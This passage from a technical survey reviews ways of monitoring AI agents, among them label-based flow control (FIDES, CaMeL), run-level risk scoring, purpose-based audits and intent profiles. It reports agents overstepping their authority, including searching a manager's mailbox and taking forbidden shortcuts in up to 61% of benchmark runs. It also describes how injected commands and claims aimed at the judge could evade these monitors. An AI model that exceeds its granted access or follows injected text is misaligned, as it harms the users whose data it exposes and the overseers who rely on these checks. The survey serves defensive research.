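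Adding agents also reduced the share of labelled calls, as did giving all the sensitive tools to a few agents. But somebody has to monitor the connections between agents, and a fully connected network has 10 connections with five agents and 190 with twenty. Gregory and colleagues suggest a sparser random network, which has 70% fewer connections on average. The one they drew for five agents had 7 of the 10 possible connections, only 30% fewer.

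The paper concludes that system design cannot remove over-labelling. This result was close to certain because the simulation contained no language model and no way to lower a label. The practical advice still seems sound, since a company that gives payroll tools to one agent and customer email to another keeps payroll labels off most of its drafts with little effort.

Xu and colleagues built a program, Sightline, to drop the labels of inputs that the output did not use. It measures the model's attention to each input as the model writes, and was trained on labelled examples to detect when that attention amounts to use. They tested it on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks in which some of the data contains injected commands. With an agent running on the small open model Qwen3-8B, Sightline removed half of the surplus labels and missed 3.9% of the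 true flows. Using the labels that remained, a simple rule against acting on untrusted data stopped all 34 attack calls.

Halving the surplus is useful, but each missed flow lets protected text continue without its label, and later checks will treat that text as harmless. The miss rate is also an average that holds only if new calls resemble those on which Xu and colleagues calibrated the program. An attacker has an incentive to write text that differs from those calls.

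### FIDES: hiding data from the planner

FIDES, an agent system by Costa and colleagues, instead keeps many labels out of the planner's context by withholding data from the planner, the model that chooses the agent's actions. Each piece of data has a list of permitted readers and a trust label, and anything derived from an untrusted source is untrusted. When a tool returns data that would make the label of the planner's context more restrictive, FIDES stores the data under a variable name and shows the planner only the name.

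Suppose a user asks an agent to summarize her last three emails and send the summary to a colleague on Slack. The planner requests the emails and receives a variable that refers to them. It passes the variable to a second language model, which has no tools, to write the summary. The planner then sends the summary to the colleague without reading it or the emails. A command hidden in an email can spoil the summary but can't make the planner call another tool.

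Some tasks require the planner to have information about the data, such as whether any email contains a meeting request. The planner can send the second model a yes-or-no question, whose answer carries at most one bit. A company may decide that one bit is too little to convey a malicious command. The planner can also read the variable directly, in which case a stricter label applies for the rest of the run.

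Before each tool call, ordinary code checks the labels against the company's policy. Costa and colleagues describe two main rules. A consequential action, such as a payment, may proceed only if everything that led to it is trusted. The agent may send data only if every recipient is permitted to read it. If the labels are correct, an email cannot bypass these rules, however it is worded.

The guarantee covers only direct flows of data. Suppose the email agent reads in a confidential file that a customer is about to lose a discount, so it sends the customer one standard brochure instead of another. Nothing from the file appears in the email, but a customer who knows how the company works could guess that the discount is ending. To prevent this, FIDES would have to forbid almost every outside action after a confidential read, which Costa and colleagues reject as too restrictive. The guarantee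 also doesn't ensure that the agent makes sensible decisions. In one test, a user asked the agent to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. Without breaking any rule, the agent changed it because one amount was large, even though it hadn't read what the payment was for.

On AgentDojo, 152 injected attacks succeeded against an ordinary GPT-4o agent. With the checks on, Costa and colleagues found no successful attacks after reviewing the cases by hand and excluding a few that the benchmark had misjudged. Hiding data without the checks still let 21 attacks through, so the guarantee comes from the checks. Hiding data helps the agent complete more tasks while the checks are on. The table shows the number of tasks completed without attacks.

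| Agent, running on GPT-4o | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 75% | 70% | 99% | 93% |
| Label checks, nothing hidden | 37% | 73% | 38% | 20% |
| FIDES with label checks | 59% | 41% | 53% | 48% |

The unweighted average task completion rate falls from 84% to 50% with FIDES, and to 42% with the label checks alone. Much of this loss is intentional, because many banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which is also how an injection works. Other failures occurred because the model mishandled variables, which should happen less often as models improve. With the reasoning model o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%.

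The test provides less evidence about confidential data. FIDES used only trust labels to decide what data to hide, so nobody measured the gain from hiding something confidential like the manager's mailbox. Costa and colleagues also marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark targeted it, but no real company has a list of the fields attackers will target.

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, a later Microsoft paper by Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), disputes the comparison itself. It points out that companies rarely let an unprotected agent act without asking a person before each consequential action, whereas an agent with labels needs to ask only when a check fails. The researchers also built Prudentia, a version of FIDES whose planner knows the labels and rules and tries to plan around them. They tested four agents on AgentDojo with o3-mini, again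 with no attacks.

| Agent | Tasks completed without asking anyone | Approvals needed in all completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No labels, asks before each consequential action | 24% | 48 |
| Label checks, nothing hidden | 36% | 32 |
| FIDES | 50% | 19 |
| Prudentia | 59% | about 17 |

By this measure, labels save work. Both comparisons are fair, but which one applies depends on how a company already supervises its agents. Introducing labels saves time where staff approve every action, but agents that were free to act will complete many fewer tasks.

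Prudentia needs fewer approvals partly because the user can vouch for a whole document. If an email contains ten tasks, she can declare the email trustworthy once instead of approving ten actions. But if the email also contains a hidden command, she has approved that too.

Kolluri and colleagues let a tool send data out if either of two conditions holds: the recipients are permitted readers, or only trusted data led to the call. This is reasonable against injections, which are their concern. But if the manager's messages come from colleagues and count as trusted, an agent that decides on its own to send them to a customer meets the second condition. To catch an agent that oversteps on its own, a company must require both conditions, which FIDES allows. Neither paper separately reports the drawbacks of requiring both.

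### CaMeL: fixing the plan in advance

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues presented in 2025, separates planning from data more strictly. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes it, one model reads only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python. A second model, which has no tools, processes untrusted data. An interpreter runs the program and tags every value with its source and permitted readers. Before each tool call, a policy written in ordinary code uses these tags to allow or refuse the call.

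An injected command can change a value, such as an address that the second model extracts from an email, but it can't add a step to the plan. The policy can also block sending anything to an address from an untrusted source. This protection prevents CaMeL from changing its plan in response to what it finds. FIDES can change its plan if the planner opens a variable and accepts the stricter label.

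In the email case, CaMeL would therefore stop a line in the contact record from causing the mailbox search, but it wouldn't stop the planner from including the search in its original plan. If it did, the only remaining protection would be the reader list on the manager's messages, and only if the policy enforced it.

Reports differ on how much CaMeL reduces the number of tasks agents complete. Kolluri and colleagues cite FIDES and CaMeL together for a loss of up to 30% on AgentDojo, although FIDES's own results with GPT-4o show drops of about 46 points in banking and Slack. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stops nearly all of the benchmark's attacks with "comparable task performance", and *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to several cooperating agents, calls the loss comparatively modest. The loss depends so much on the model and the kind of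 task that a single percentage is a poor guide for a company's own agents. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey of methods for recording what agents do, that CaMeL has passed peer review but FIDES is still a preprint.

### SafetyDrift: scoring the run before the harm

Label checks act only when the data is about to leave. *SAFETYDRIFT* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) tries to raise the alarm earlier. In its example, a user asks an agent to summarise customer feedback for the team. The agent searches the records, reads customers' emails, saves a working file and sends a message that still contains raw customer data. A monitor that judged each step separately would probably approve all four.

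SafetyDrift instead keeps a running score with three parts: the most sensitive data the agent has read so far, the most powerful kind of tool it has used, and whether its actions can be undone. The first two parts can rise but never fall. If $d_t$ is the data exposure after step $t$ and $d'$ is the sensitivity of what the agent reads next, then

$$d_{t+1}=\max(d_t,d')$$

This applies the join from Denning's lattice to a whole run. Twelve rules map the three parts to one of five risk levels, from safe to violated. A run counts as violated once the agent has read sensitive data and done something irreversible over the network.

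The program then estimates what will happen next with a Markov chain, a model in which the chance of each next state depends only on the present one. An invented chain shows the calculation. Before any sensitive read, a run moves to the state "has read" with probability 0.4 and otherwise ends safely. After the read, at each step it stays in that state with probability 0.2, commits a violation with probability 0.2, or ends safely with probability 0.6. Let $r$ be the chance that a run in the state "has read" eventually commits a violation. It may do so on the next step, or it may stay where it is and face the same chance again, so

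$$r=0.2+0.2\,r\quad\Rightarrow\quad r=\frac{0.2}{0.8}=0.25$$

Before the read, the eventual risk is $0.4\times0.25=0.10$. For larger chains, the same result comes from a matrix formula. If $Q$ holds the probabilities of moving between unfinished states and $v$ the probabilities of moving from each of them straight to a violation, the eventual risks are

$$(I-Q)^{-1}v=\begin{pmatrix}1&-0.4\\0&0.8\end{pmatrix}^{-1}\begin{pmatrix}0\\0.2\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.10\\0.25\end{pmatrix}$$

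A monitor with a threshold of 0.2 would raise the alarm when the agent reads sensitive data, before anything has left the company. Out of 1,000 runs, it would flag 400, of which 100 would go on to commit a violation and 300 would be false alarms.

In Dhodapkar and Pishori's own chain, runs have no safe ending, so the risk of an eventual violation is 1.0 from every state. They admit that real agents finish their work and stop. Their monitor instead uses the chance of a violation within a fixed number of steps. To estimate the probabilities, they ran Claude Sonnet on 40 simulated tasks and collected 357 runs. They kept 72 runs for the test, 38 of which contained a violation.

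| Monitor | Violations caught | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword rule | 45% | 56% |
| Language model that judges each step separately | 53% | 38% |
| SafetyDrift | 95% | 12% |

SafetyDrift also gave its warning 3.7 steps ahead on average. But the monitor knows what kind of task it is watching, and the kind of task nearly settles the matter:

| Kind of task | Runs | Runs with a violation |
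|---|---|---|
| Research and communication | 100 | 100 |
| Data handling | 100 | 80 |
| System administration | 90 | 4 |
| Code debugging | 67 | 2 |

A rule that flagged every run in the top two rows and no others would catch 180 of the 186 violations, or 97%, and wrongly flag 20 of the 171 harmless runs, or 12%. That is as good as SafetyDrift's results on its test runs, which had almost the same mix of tasks. The experiment therefore provides little evidence that the accumulated score adds anything to knowing the type of task.

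It's also unclear how many of the violations were real. The program records that an agent sent an email after reading sensitive data but doesn't check what the email contained, so an agent that removed every customer's name would still count as having leaked them. Dhodapkar and Pishori acknowledge that this over-labelling may inflate the figures for communication tasks.

Another result is awkward for the data-based view. SafetyDrift's chain predicted a run's next state more accurately when data exposure was removed from the score (81%, up from 74%), and slightly less accurately when the tools were removed. SafetyDrift explains that an agent that reads sensitive data nearly always moves to a more powerful tool at the same step or the next, so the exposure scale adds little to the prediction. The scale is kept because without it the program could not distinguish an agent that has read credentials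 from one that has read a public page. SafetyDrift also needs past runs of each kind of task, so it loses the data-based view's independence from history.

### Missing and wrong labels

All of these systems assume that the data has labels, but most company archives have few. Costa and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest inferring labels from existing information. In their tests, they treat an email's sender and recipients as its permitted readers, although someone may have shared it more widely since. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026), which presents FlowSeal, proposes taking labels from existing access lists or letting people register their own protected information.

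Access lists are a sensible starting point for labeling data, but they contain the same mistakes that make agents hard to control. If user A can open the manager's mailbox because an administrator once gave her department too much access, a label inferred from the list will include her as a permitted reader. A data monitor that uses reader lists also needs good identity records, because it has to know who the recipients are.

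A company must choose a default for data with no label. If unlabelled files count as public, the monitor will miss leaks from them. If they count as confidential, an agent that opens one old file can send nothing afterwards. *APPA* (2026) lets companies introduce labels gradually and use tools without them, though its formal result covers only the labels a company has established. Gradual labelling seems the realistic course. A company could begin with payroll, legal files and managers' mailboxes, and accept that for now it will not notice leaks from elsewhere.

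Wrong labels do more harm in one direction than in the other. Suppose a company wrongly marks 2% of its harmless documents as confidential, and an agent reads 20 harmless documents in a run. The chance that it meets at least one of the wrong labels is

$$1-0.98^{20}\approx0.33$$

The join always keeps the strictest label, so a third of such runs would be labelled confidential by mistake. Labelling a confidential document public affects only the runs that read it, but in those runs the monitor misses the leak. Somebody will complain about a blocked email and get an overly strict label corrected, but a confidential file can keep a public label for years.

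### Inspecting content

The privacy objection to identity monitoring was that it profiles employees. Monitoring data requires less information about their habits, but it may require reading what they write. This happens when a company searches its archives for sensitive material to label. For example, a program that looks for medical details in people's mail has to read that mail. Once the labels exist, the checks can run on labels alone.

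FlowSeal shows how a monitor can inspect content while revealing little of it. A language model checks an agent's outgoing message against the protected records and returns only SAFE or BLOCKED. These answers can still leak information if someone can ask often enough. User A could have the agent draft a series of messages, each with a different guess about the manager's bonus, and note which ones the checker blocks. Ten well-chosen yes-or-no answers can distinguish 1,024 possibilities, so such a checker needs a limit on attempts.

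According to Resilient Cyber, Protegrity replaces sensitive values before an agent receives them. A customer's account number becomes a token, an arbitrary string that stands for the same account wherever it appears. An agent can then count a customer's orders or match records from two databases without learning the number. This works well for database columns but less well for the manager's mailbox, where the sensitive part may be an ordinary sentence about a colleague's performance.

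The monitor's own records also need protection. A full history of each piece of data, including its content at every step, would be a second copy of the company's most sensitive material, and Wang and colleagues list privacy-aware auditing among the field's open problems. If the log contains only labels and document numbers, an analyst can trace text from the manager's mailbox to a draft without reading the email or the draft. But when the monitor raises an alarm, the analyst usually has to open both to check whether the alarm was correct.

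## The case for judging actions against a stated purpose

An analyst can compare the manager's email with the customer's draft to see whether words passed from one to the other. But the analyst can't tell from the agent's name or the path of the text whether they should have, because that depends on why the agent searched the mailbox. On the purpose-based view, the analyst must judge this against a written statement of what the agent is for.

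The idea comes from privacy law. European law and American law on medical and financial records both restrict the purposes for which an organisation may use personal data, so researchers had to work out how to tell one purpose from another in a log. Hospitals were their usual example. Petković, Prandi and Zannone (2011) mention in *Purpose Control* that staff at the Geneva University Hospitals opened more than 20,000 records a day, too many to check by hand.

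### Two identical log lines

Their example is set in an invented hospital. Jane, a patient, has not agreed to let the hospital use her data for research. Bob, a cardiologist, treats her and also takes part in a clinical trial. The hospital's log contains these two lines.

| User | Role | Action | Object | Task | Case | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bob | cardiologist | read | Jane's clinical record | medical examination | HT-1 | 14 March, 10:10 |
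| Bob | cardiologist | read | Jane's clinical record | medical examination | HT-11 | 15 April, 15:01 |

In March, Bob was treating Jane. In April, he was looking for patients for his trial, and he gave treatment as his reason because the system would otherwise have shown him only patients who had agreed to research. The lines are identical except for the time and the case number, which is a serial number for a course of treatment.

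To an identity monitor, both log lines show the right doctor in the right role. It might flag how fast Bob worked in April, since the log runs from case HT-10 to case HT-20 in a quarter of an hour, but it would flag nothing if he had looked up only Jane. A data monitor could label Jane's record "treatment only" and raise an alarm when something from it enters the list of trial candidates. But if Bob reads the record and decides that Jane is unsuitable, he has still used it for research, and the monitor raises no alarm because none of the data has moved.

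So neither who acted nor what data moved determines why the action was taken. This argument shows less than it may seem to, because a purpose monitor can't observe Bob's intentions either. It has the same log, and it can tell the two lines apart only by using other information, such as the surrounding lines or a written account of what treatment involves. *Privacy through Accountability* describes an automatic checker that avoids the problem by testing audit logs against privacy policies on matters such as timing, but returning the clauses about purpose for somebody to check by other means.

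### Replaying the log against an approved procedure

Petković and colleagues treat a purpose as a procedure. In their hospital example, treatment starts when a patient visits a general practitioner (GP). The GP makes a diagnosis or refers her to a cardiologist, who may order scans or laboratory tests before the case returns to the GP. The GP then prescribes treatment and discharges her. Data counts as used for treatment only if the logged tasks follow an order that the procedure allows.

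Their algorithm replays, in order, all the log entries with one case number. It keeps a list of the points the procedure could have reached. For each new entry, it checks whether the task is already under way at one of these points or could come next. If the entry fits none of them, the algorithm reports a violation. It needs a list because a log can be ambiguous. When Bob orders a scan, he may or may not be about to order laboratory tests too, so the algorithm keeps both possibilities until a later entry rules one out.

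Case HT-1 has 16 entries, by the GP, Bob and a radiologist, and all of them fit the procedure. Case HT-11 has one entry, in which a cardiologist reads the record of a patient whom no GP has referred. Treatment doesn't start that way, so the algorithm flags it. Petković and colleagues prove that, if every loop in the procedure contains a step that the log records, the algorithm always finishes and accepts a log exactly when the procedure could have produced it.

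Bob could try to avoid detection by entering HT-1 as the case number in April, but this would work only if he read the record at about the same time as a legitimate access in that case. To fake a new course of treatment, he would need help from colleagues in other roles. But if he reads Jane's record during a real appointment and remembers it for the trial, the log shows a perfect course of treatment and the algorithm accepts it.

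It also raises false alarms over good doctors. A doctor who asks a colleague for a second opinion by telephone leaves a gap in the log, and one who departs from the procedure in an emergency looks like a violator. Because the algorithm accepts any action within a task already under way, the hospital still needs ordinary permission checks.

This method would work well for an AI agent that processes every invoice in the same five steps. Software could attach the case number, so the agent couldn't choose a false one as Bob did. The email agent is harder to check because it chooses its own steps. A procedure loose enough to allow every good way of writing an email would probably also allow the mailbox search.

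### Actions that belong to a plan

Tschantz, Datta and Wing (2012), in *Formalizing and Enforcing Purpose Restrictions in Privacy Policies*, count an action as done for a purpose if it is part of a plan for achieving that purpose, even if the plan fails. Their definition does not rely on a fixed procedure.

In their example, a hospital doctor also owns a private practice that analyses X-rays. The hospital lets him refer patients there only for treatment, but he earns money from each referral. To audit him, somebody first builds a Markov decision process, a model of the situations that can arise, the actions available in each and the probability of each result. A reward $r(s,a)$ states how far action $a$ in situation $s$ serves treatment, and a discount $\gamma$ below 1 makes later rewards worth less. If $V^*(s)$ is the most that anyone could still achieve from situation $s$, the value of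 an action is

$$Q^*(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V^*(s')$$

The audit reports a violation if $Q^*(s,a)<V^*(s)$, because somebody who cared only about treatment would have chosen a better action. It also flags actions that achieve nothing, such as another referral after the diagnosis.

A diagnosis is worth 12 in the example. The doctor can read 90% of X-rays himself, and his practice reaches a diagnosis for 80% of the rest. With a discount of 0.9, the values after the X-ray are as follows.

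| X-ray | Best possible value | Value of a referral | Result of the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| doctor can read it | $12$ | $0.9\times12=10.8$ | violation |
| doctor cannot read it | $0.9\times0.8\times12=8.64$ | $8.64$ | no violation found |

Even if the X-ray is unreadable, the doctor may have made the referral for the money. Tschantz and colleagues call this "tenable deniability" and conclude that an audit can prove a violation but in practice can't prove that somebody obeyed. They overstate this when they claim that a doctor who wanted only profit could follow exactly the same strategy. By their own numbers, he would also refer the X-rays he could read, so an auditor with enough of his cases might catch him.

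Their definition fits ordinary usage fairly well. They surveyed people about a case worker who shared a patient's record under a rule that allowed this only for treatment, and kept 187 responses. When the case worker planned to treat the patient but the treatment failed, 95% said he had obeyed the rule. When he planned to cut costs but the treatment worked, 71% said he had broken it. The paper acknowledges that the questions mentioned his plan explicitly, which may have steered the answers.

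The plan test gives the wrong result for the email agent. If the manager's messages would improve the email, searching for them is part of the best plan for writing it, so the search passes the test. The agent acted for the right purpose but broke a limit on how it could pursue it. An auditor could build that limit into the model only after somebody had stated it.

The models also take effort to build and time to run. An audit with 16,250 situations took between four and 70 minutes on a laptop of the time, and a model of office correspondence would need a list of the situations that can arise, which nobody has. Later work brought the plan test closer to Bob's case. *Purpose Restrictions on Information Use* (Tschantz, Datta and Wing, 2013) extends the test from actions to the use of information. *A Declarative Framework for Specifying and Enforcing Purpose-aware Policies* (2015) combines plans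 with procedures, and checks both whether a person may take an action for a purpose and whether that purpose is still achievable.

### The Intent Profile

Copty and colleagues at Microsoft replace the formal model with a written profile and let a language model judge the agent's behaviour against it. They draw the profile from three sources that they assume to be authentic: organisational policy ($O$), the description of the agent's role ($R$) and the developer's configuration ($D$), which includes the agent's instructions and tools. If the sources conflict, the order of precedence is

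$$O\succ R\succ D$$

A lower source may fill a gap in a higher one but can't permit what the higher one forbids. Suppose the developer gave the email agent a tool that can search any mailbox, but company policy forbids opening other people's mail. The policy takes precedence, so the agent may use the tool only on its user's own mailbox. The user's request may be mistaken or hostile, so it is not one of the sources, and the monitor judges it against the profile like everything else.

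A language model turns the sources into a profile $P$ with five parts. For the email agent, they might look like this.

| Part | Content | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | mission, expected results, criteria for success | follow-up emails that sales staff can use |
| Function | tasks and workflows | draft and revise emails to existing customers |
| Tools | permitted tools and conditions on their use | search only the user's own mailbox |
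| Data | permitted sources and uses | use customer history only when the email concerns an earlier order |
| Boundary | prohibited behaviour, and when to refuse, redirect or escalate | never open another person's mail |

A run $\tau$ consists of a request, a starting context and a series of behaviours $a_1,\dots,a_T$. These include answers, plans and changes to the agent's memory as well as tool calls. Let $C(a_t,h_t,P)$ be 1 if behaviour $a_t$ in context $h_t$ is consistent with the profile and 0 if it isn't. The run $\tau$ drifts exactly when the smallest of these values is 0:

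$$\min_{1\le t\le T}C(a_t,h_t,P)=0$$

An agent has drifted if even one step is inconsistent with its purpose, however good the other steps are. With this profile, the email agent drifts when it searches the manager's mailbox. It had already drifted when it queried the customer history, unless the email concerned an earlier order. The context $h_t$ allows identical actions to receive different verdicts, as Bob's two log lines should. $C$ defines a correct judgement, which a real monitor has to approximate.

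Copty and colleagues also divide requests into four classes. The monitor assigns the first one in the table that applies.

| Class | Condition | Example for the email agent |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious | has an explicit attack objective | a hidden line asks for the customer list to go to an outsider |
| Abusive | deliberately puts the agent to another use | a user disguises her homework as a customer email |
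| Out-of-scope | falls outside the profile, with no such intention | a user asks for help with her rental contract |
| Benign | fits the profile | a user asks for a follow-up email |

These classes describe what the agent receives rather than what it does, which is where drift occurs. In the original email case, the agent drifted even though the request was benign.

### Results on requests

Copty and colleagues built a benchmark to test whether a profile helps classify requests. A fixed procedure chose each sample's agent, action and class, and GPT-5.4 then wrote matching policies, configuration and conversation. Of 1,000 samples, 11 failed format checks and a second model, Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1, rejected 102, leaving 887 samples across 35 agents. People reviewed 100 of these samples and agreed with 98 of the labels.

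The results use the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of a classifier's positive verdicts that are right) with recall (the share of true cases that it finds):

$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

An F1 score combines precision and recall, and is closer to the lower of the two. A classifier that found only 4% of out-of-scope requests would score about 8%, even if 90% of the requests it flagged were out of scope. Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for the four classes. DeepSeek-V4-Pro classified the requests in all three versions of the test.

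| What the classifier received besides the request and its context | Macro-F1 | Malicious | Abusive | Out-of-scope | Benign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 43% | 41% | 70% | 2% | 60% |
| policies, role and configuration | 45% | 50% | 57% | 8% | 64% |
| Intent Profile | 79% | 72% | 86% | 76% | 82% |

The 34-point gain has a 95% confidence interval of 29.5 to 39 points after accounting for the choice of agents. Most of the gain comes from requests that look innocent. With the original documents, the classifier labeled more than half of the out-of-scope requests benign, and the profile corrected most of these errors. The profile also lowered recall for abusive requests by 16 points, but the classifier assigned the extra misses to the other two classes of unwanted request, so a monitor would still have flagged them.

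The original documents helped surprisingly little, given that the profile is derived entirely from them. Copty and colleagues attribute the gain to the way the profile organises the information. They may be right, since a list of prohibited tasks is easier to apply than several pages of policy. But MAI-Thinking-1 extracted the profiles and had also selected which samples were clear enough to keep. The profile-based classifier therefore used profiles from a model whose outputs had already matched the test labels. A fairer comparison would use profiles from a model that had no part in building the benchmark.

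### Results on completed runs

The second experiment used an outside benchmark, AgentDojo, with 10,536 runs of an unprotected GPT-4o agent. In 2,480 of them, the agent fully achieved an injected command's objective, and the monitors had to tell these hijacked runs from the rest. All four monitors also ran on GPT-4o and scored each run. One, AlignmentCheck, is an existing monitor that compares the agent's behaviour with the user's request.

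The main measure was AUROC, the area under a curve that plots the detection rate against the false alarm rate as the threshold changes. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen hijacked run scores higher than a randomly chosen run that was not hijacked, with ties counted as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Monitor | AUROC | Precision at threshold 0.5 | Recall at threshold 0.5 |
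|---|---|---|---|
| run only | 0.843 | 65.3% | 70.1% |
| run and agent configuration | 0.897 | 68.4% | 91.4% |
| AlignmentCheck | 0.909 | 95.9% | 91.2% |
| run and Intent Profile | 0.949 | 75.9% | 93.3% |

The profile-based monitor gave the best ranking but raised many more false alarms at the threshold of 0.5. By these percentages, it caught about 2,314 hijacked runs and wrongly flagged about 735 others, while AlignmentCheck caught about 2,262 and wrongly flagged about 97. The profile-based monitor therefore caught 52 more hijacked runs but raised about 640 more false alarms.

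Even the lead in AUROC is fragile. AlignmentCheck normally answers yes or no, and Copty and colleagues changed it to return a score. Suppose one ignored the exact scores and kept only whether each was above or below 0.5. AlignmentCheck flags 91.2% of the hijacked runs and about 1.2% of the others, so its AUROC would be

$$\frac{1+0.912-0.012}{2}=0.950$$

This equals the profile's result. AlignmentCheck's published figure is lower because it must have scored nearly all the hijacked runs it missed below the harmless ones. An analyst who acts only on alarms would never notice that difference in scores. Copty and colleagues report that the profile did better over most of the curve, especially at low false alarm rates, and a better threshold might well remove many of the profile's false alarms. But they give precise figures for only one threshold, and at that threshold AlignmentCheck looks more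 useful.

AgentDojo also can't test the profile's main advantage. It treats the user's request as trustworthy, and its only attacks are injected commands, so no user asks an agent to leave its role. Only 97 of the runs had no attack, so even a monitor that flagged none of them could still raise false alarms on about 3% of ordinary work. The benchmark's four agents all ran on the same model.

Copty and colleagues acknowledge these limits and also note that their benchmark uses short, invented summaries instead of real company policies. Neither experiment covers the email case, in which the agent oversteps on its own.

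### Monitors that check only the current request

AlignmentCheck belongs to a family of monitors that take the user's request as their standard. *Get my drift?* (2024) presents another, TaskTracker, which examines the numbers inside a language model as it reads, known as activations. It records them once after the model has read only the user's task, $x_{\text{pri}}$, and again after the model has read the full input $x$, including any documents:

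$$\Delta=\text{Act}(x)-\text{Act}(x_{\text{pri}})$$

A simple classifier learns which differences indicate that the model has taken on a new task from the documents. This requires access to the model's internals, which a company that rents its model from a provider doesn't have. Task Shield, as Copty and colleagues describe it, works without this access by checking whether each instruction and tool call contributes to the user's goals.

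Suppose user A asks the email agent what the manager has written about next year's bonuses, and the agent searches the mailbox and tells her. TaskTracker detects no new task, because the user requested the search. Task Shield finds that the search contributes to the user's goal, and AlignmentCheck finds that the agent did what its user wanted. These checks give no grounds for an alarm, because the request itself departed from the agent's purpose. A profile that forbids opening other people's mail gives the monitor a standard that the search violates.

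The request is still useful evidence. If an injected command makes the agent write to a second customer whom user A never mentioned, the draft may fit the profile perfectly, and the monitor can tell that she didn't ask for it only by checking her request. Copty and colleagues' monitor therefore receives both the request and the profile. AlignmentCheck raises few false alarms, which suggests that when users are honest, the request is a very good standard and the profile should supplement it.

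### Incomplete profiles and fallible judges

No profile covers everything. The order of precedence settles conflicts between sources, but not cases that none of them address. If no source mentioned customer history, for example, the monitor would have no rule to apply, so a company needs to decide in advance whether to allow actions that aren't covered. It could reasonably let the agent read ordinary business records by default and require approval for mailboxes, payroll and anything that leaves the company.

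Profiles also become outdated. *Nautilus Compass* (2026) describes one way to maintain a reference. Its monitor compares requests with stored examples of wanted and unwanted ones, and users mark each alarm as right or wrong. The program uses their answers to propose new examples, then tests the old and new sets before changing anything. It asks first about requests near the threshold, which should cut labelling work tenfold, though this estimate comes from theory, not a trial with users. The method has the same weakness as a moving baseline. If user A may mark the alarm about the manager's bonuses as false, she teaches the monitor to accept her own misuse, so someone other than the agent's users should approve changes.

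Copty and colleagues have a language model extract each agent's profile from documents once, and again only when the configuration or policies change. This requires few model calls, but it relies on the documents being complete. Real policies are scattered across manuals, permission settings and unrecorded habits, and the model can't extract a rule that no document contains.

*AgenticOS* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a proposed operating system for agents, requires every agent to submit this statement as a manifest before it starts. The manifest lists the agent's inputs, output targets, tools, permitted websites and the points at which a person must confirm an action. The system creates only the interfaces that the manifest lists, so an agent that has not declared network access cannot reach a network. An agent that wrote its own manifest could add the manager's mailbox. Zhao and colleagues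 assume that manifests come from trusted management, so a person still has to decide what belongs in them.

The most serious objection is that the judge makes mistakes and may be open to manipulation. At the 0.5 threshold, the profile-based monitor missed about 7% of the hijacked runs and wrongly flagged about 9% of the others. At that rate, a company with 10,000 runs a day would get around 900 false alarms. The number may be lower in practice, because most of the harmless runs in the test contained failed attacks, and ordinary work may look less suspicious. The judge also reads the same untrusted text as the agent, so an attacker can include a claim meant for the judge, such as that the manager approved the search. The attacks in AgentDojo target the agent, so the results don't show how often such claims would mislead the judge.

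A company can depend less on the judge by turning the precise parts of the profile into ordinary code. A program can enforce "search only the user's own mailbox" without interpreting anything. FIDES and CaMeL already enforce such rules, but the rules have to come from somewhere, and a profile could provide them. The language model would then judge only questions that require interpretation, such as whether an email concerns an earlier order. It would still make mistakes on those questions, so its verdict should probably lead a person to review the case rather than automatically end the agent's access.

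### Records the judge still needs

A monitor that judges actions against a statement of purpose still needs the identity and data records, because most of the statement's rules refer to them. The monitor must know which agent acted to select the right profile, and it can't if six agents share an account. The profiles in the AgentDojo test also included rules about where the values in a tool call may come from, which a monitor can check reliably only with a record of the data's origin. The email agent's rules would require the following records.

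| Rule | Identity record | Data record |
|---|---|---|
| search only the user's own mailbox | which user the agent acts for | whose mailbox it searched |
| use customer history only when the email concerns an earlier order | which request the query belongs to | what the agent read and what the draft contains |
| take the recipient's address only from the contact record | which agent wrote the email | where the address came from |

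Zhao and colleagues would log the caller, the capability it used, digests of the input and output (short codes that identify a text without storing it), the decision and the version of the policy in force. If the company changes a profile in June to forbid the use of customer history, an analyst reviewing a run from May needs the version to judge it by the May profile. The log also needs something like Petković and colleagues' case number, which connects each step to the request that started it. Without one, an analyst who finds two mailbox searches by the same agent can't tell which was for the email user A requested.

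## Which departures show in identity records and which in data records

Departures range from obvious to barely visible in a log. The Authorization Drift Benchmark, which Cao and colleagues built around problems like the email case, offers varied examples to compare. Its 648 tasks come from seven fields, including IT, research and finance, and none involves an attacker. In each task, the agent is supposed to have a way to finish the work within its authority, but it also has tempting shortcuts that exceed that authority. There are 3,911 shortcuts in all, and most tasks have six.

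Each shortcut crosses one of four boundaries. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4.6 crossed each one, counted by task (at least one crossing in four attempts) and by individual run.

| Boundary | How an agent crosses it | Tasks | Single runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | reads or keeps information that the task does not need | 54.2% | 45.2% |
| Tools | uses a tool beyond its authorised purpose | 18.7% | 14.3% |
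| Scope | affects people or systems beyond those in the request | 16.2% | 12.8% |
| Time | stores information or schedules follow-ups for a one-off task | 20.1% | 15.3% |

A program detects drift by comparing the agent's tool calls with a list of calls forbidden for that task. A language model separately judges whether the agent finished the work. The model is given the run without the forbidden steps, so that the agent can't score higher by being extra helpful.

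### Results of the stress test

Cao and colleagues collected 25,207 runs from 13 models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and five Qwen models each completed at least 90% of their runs and drifted in 43% to 61%. Llama-4-Maverick drifted in only 3%, but it completed just 27%, so it had fewer chances to overstep. Size alone doesn't explain the differences. Two Qwen models, with 35 billion and 397 billion parameters, both completed about 92% of runs, but the smaller one drifted in 61% and the larger one in 43%.

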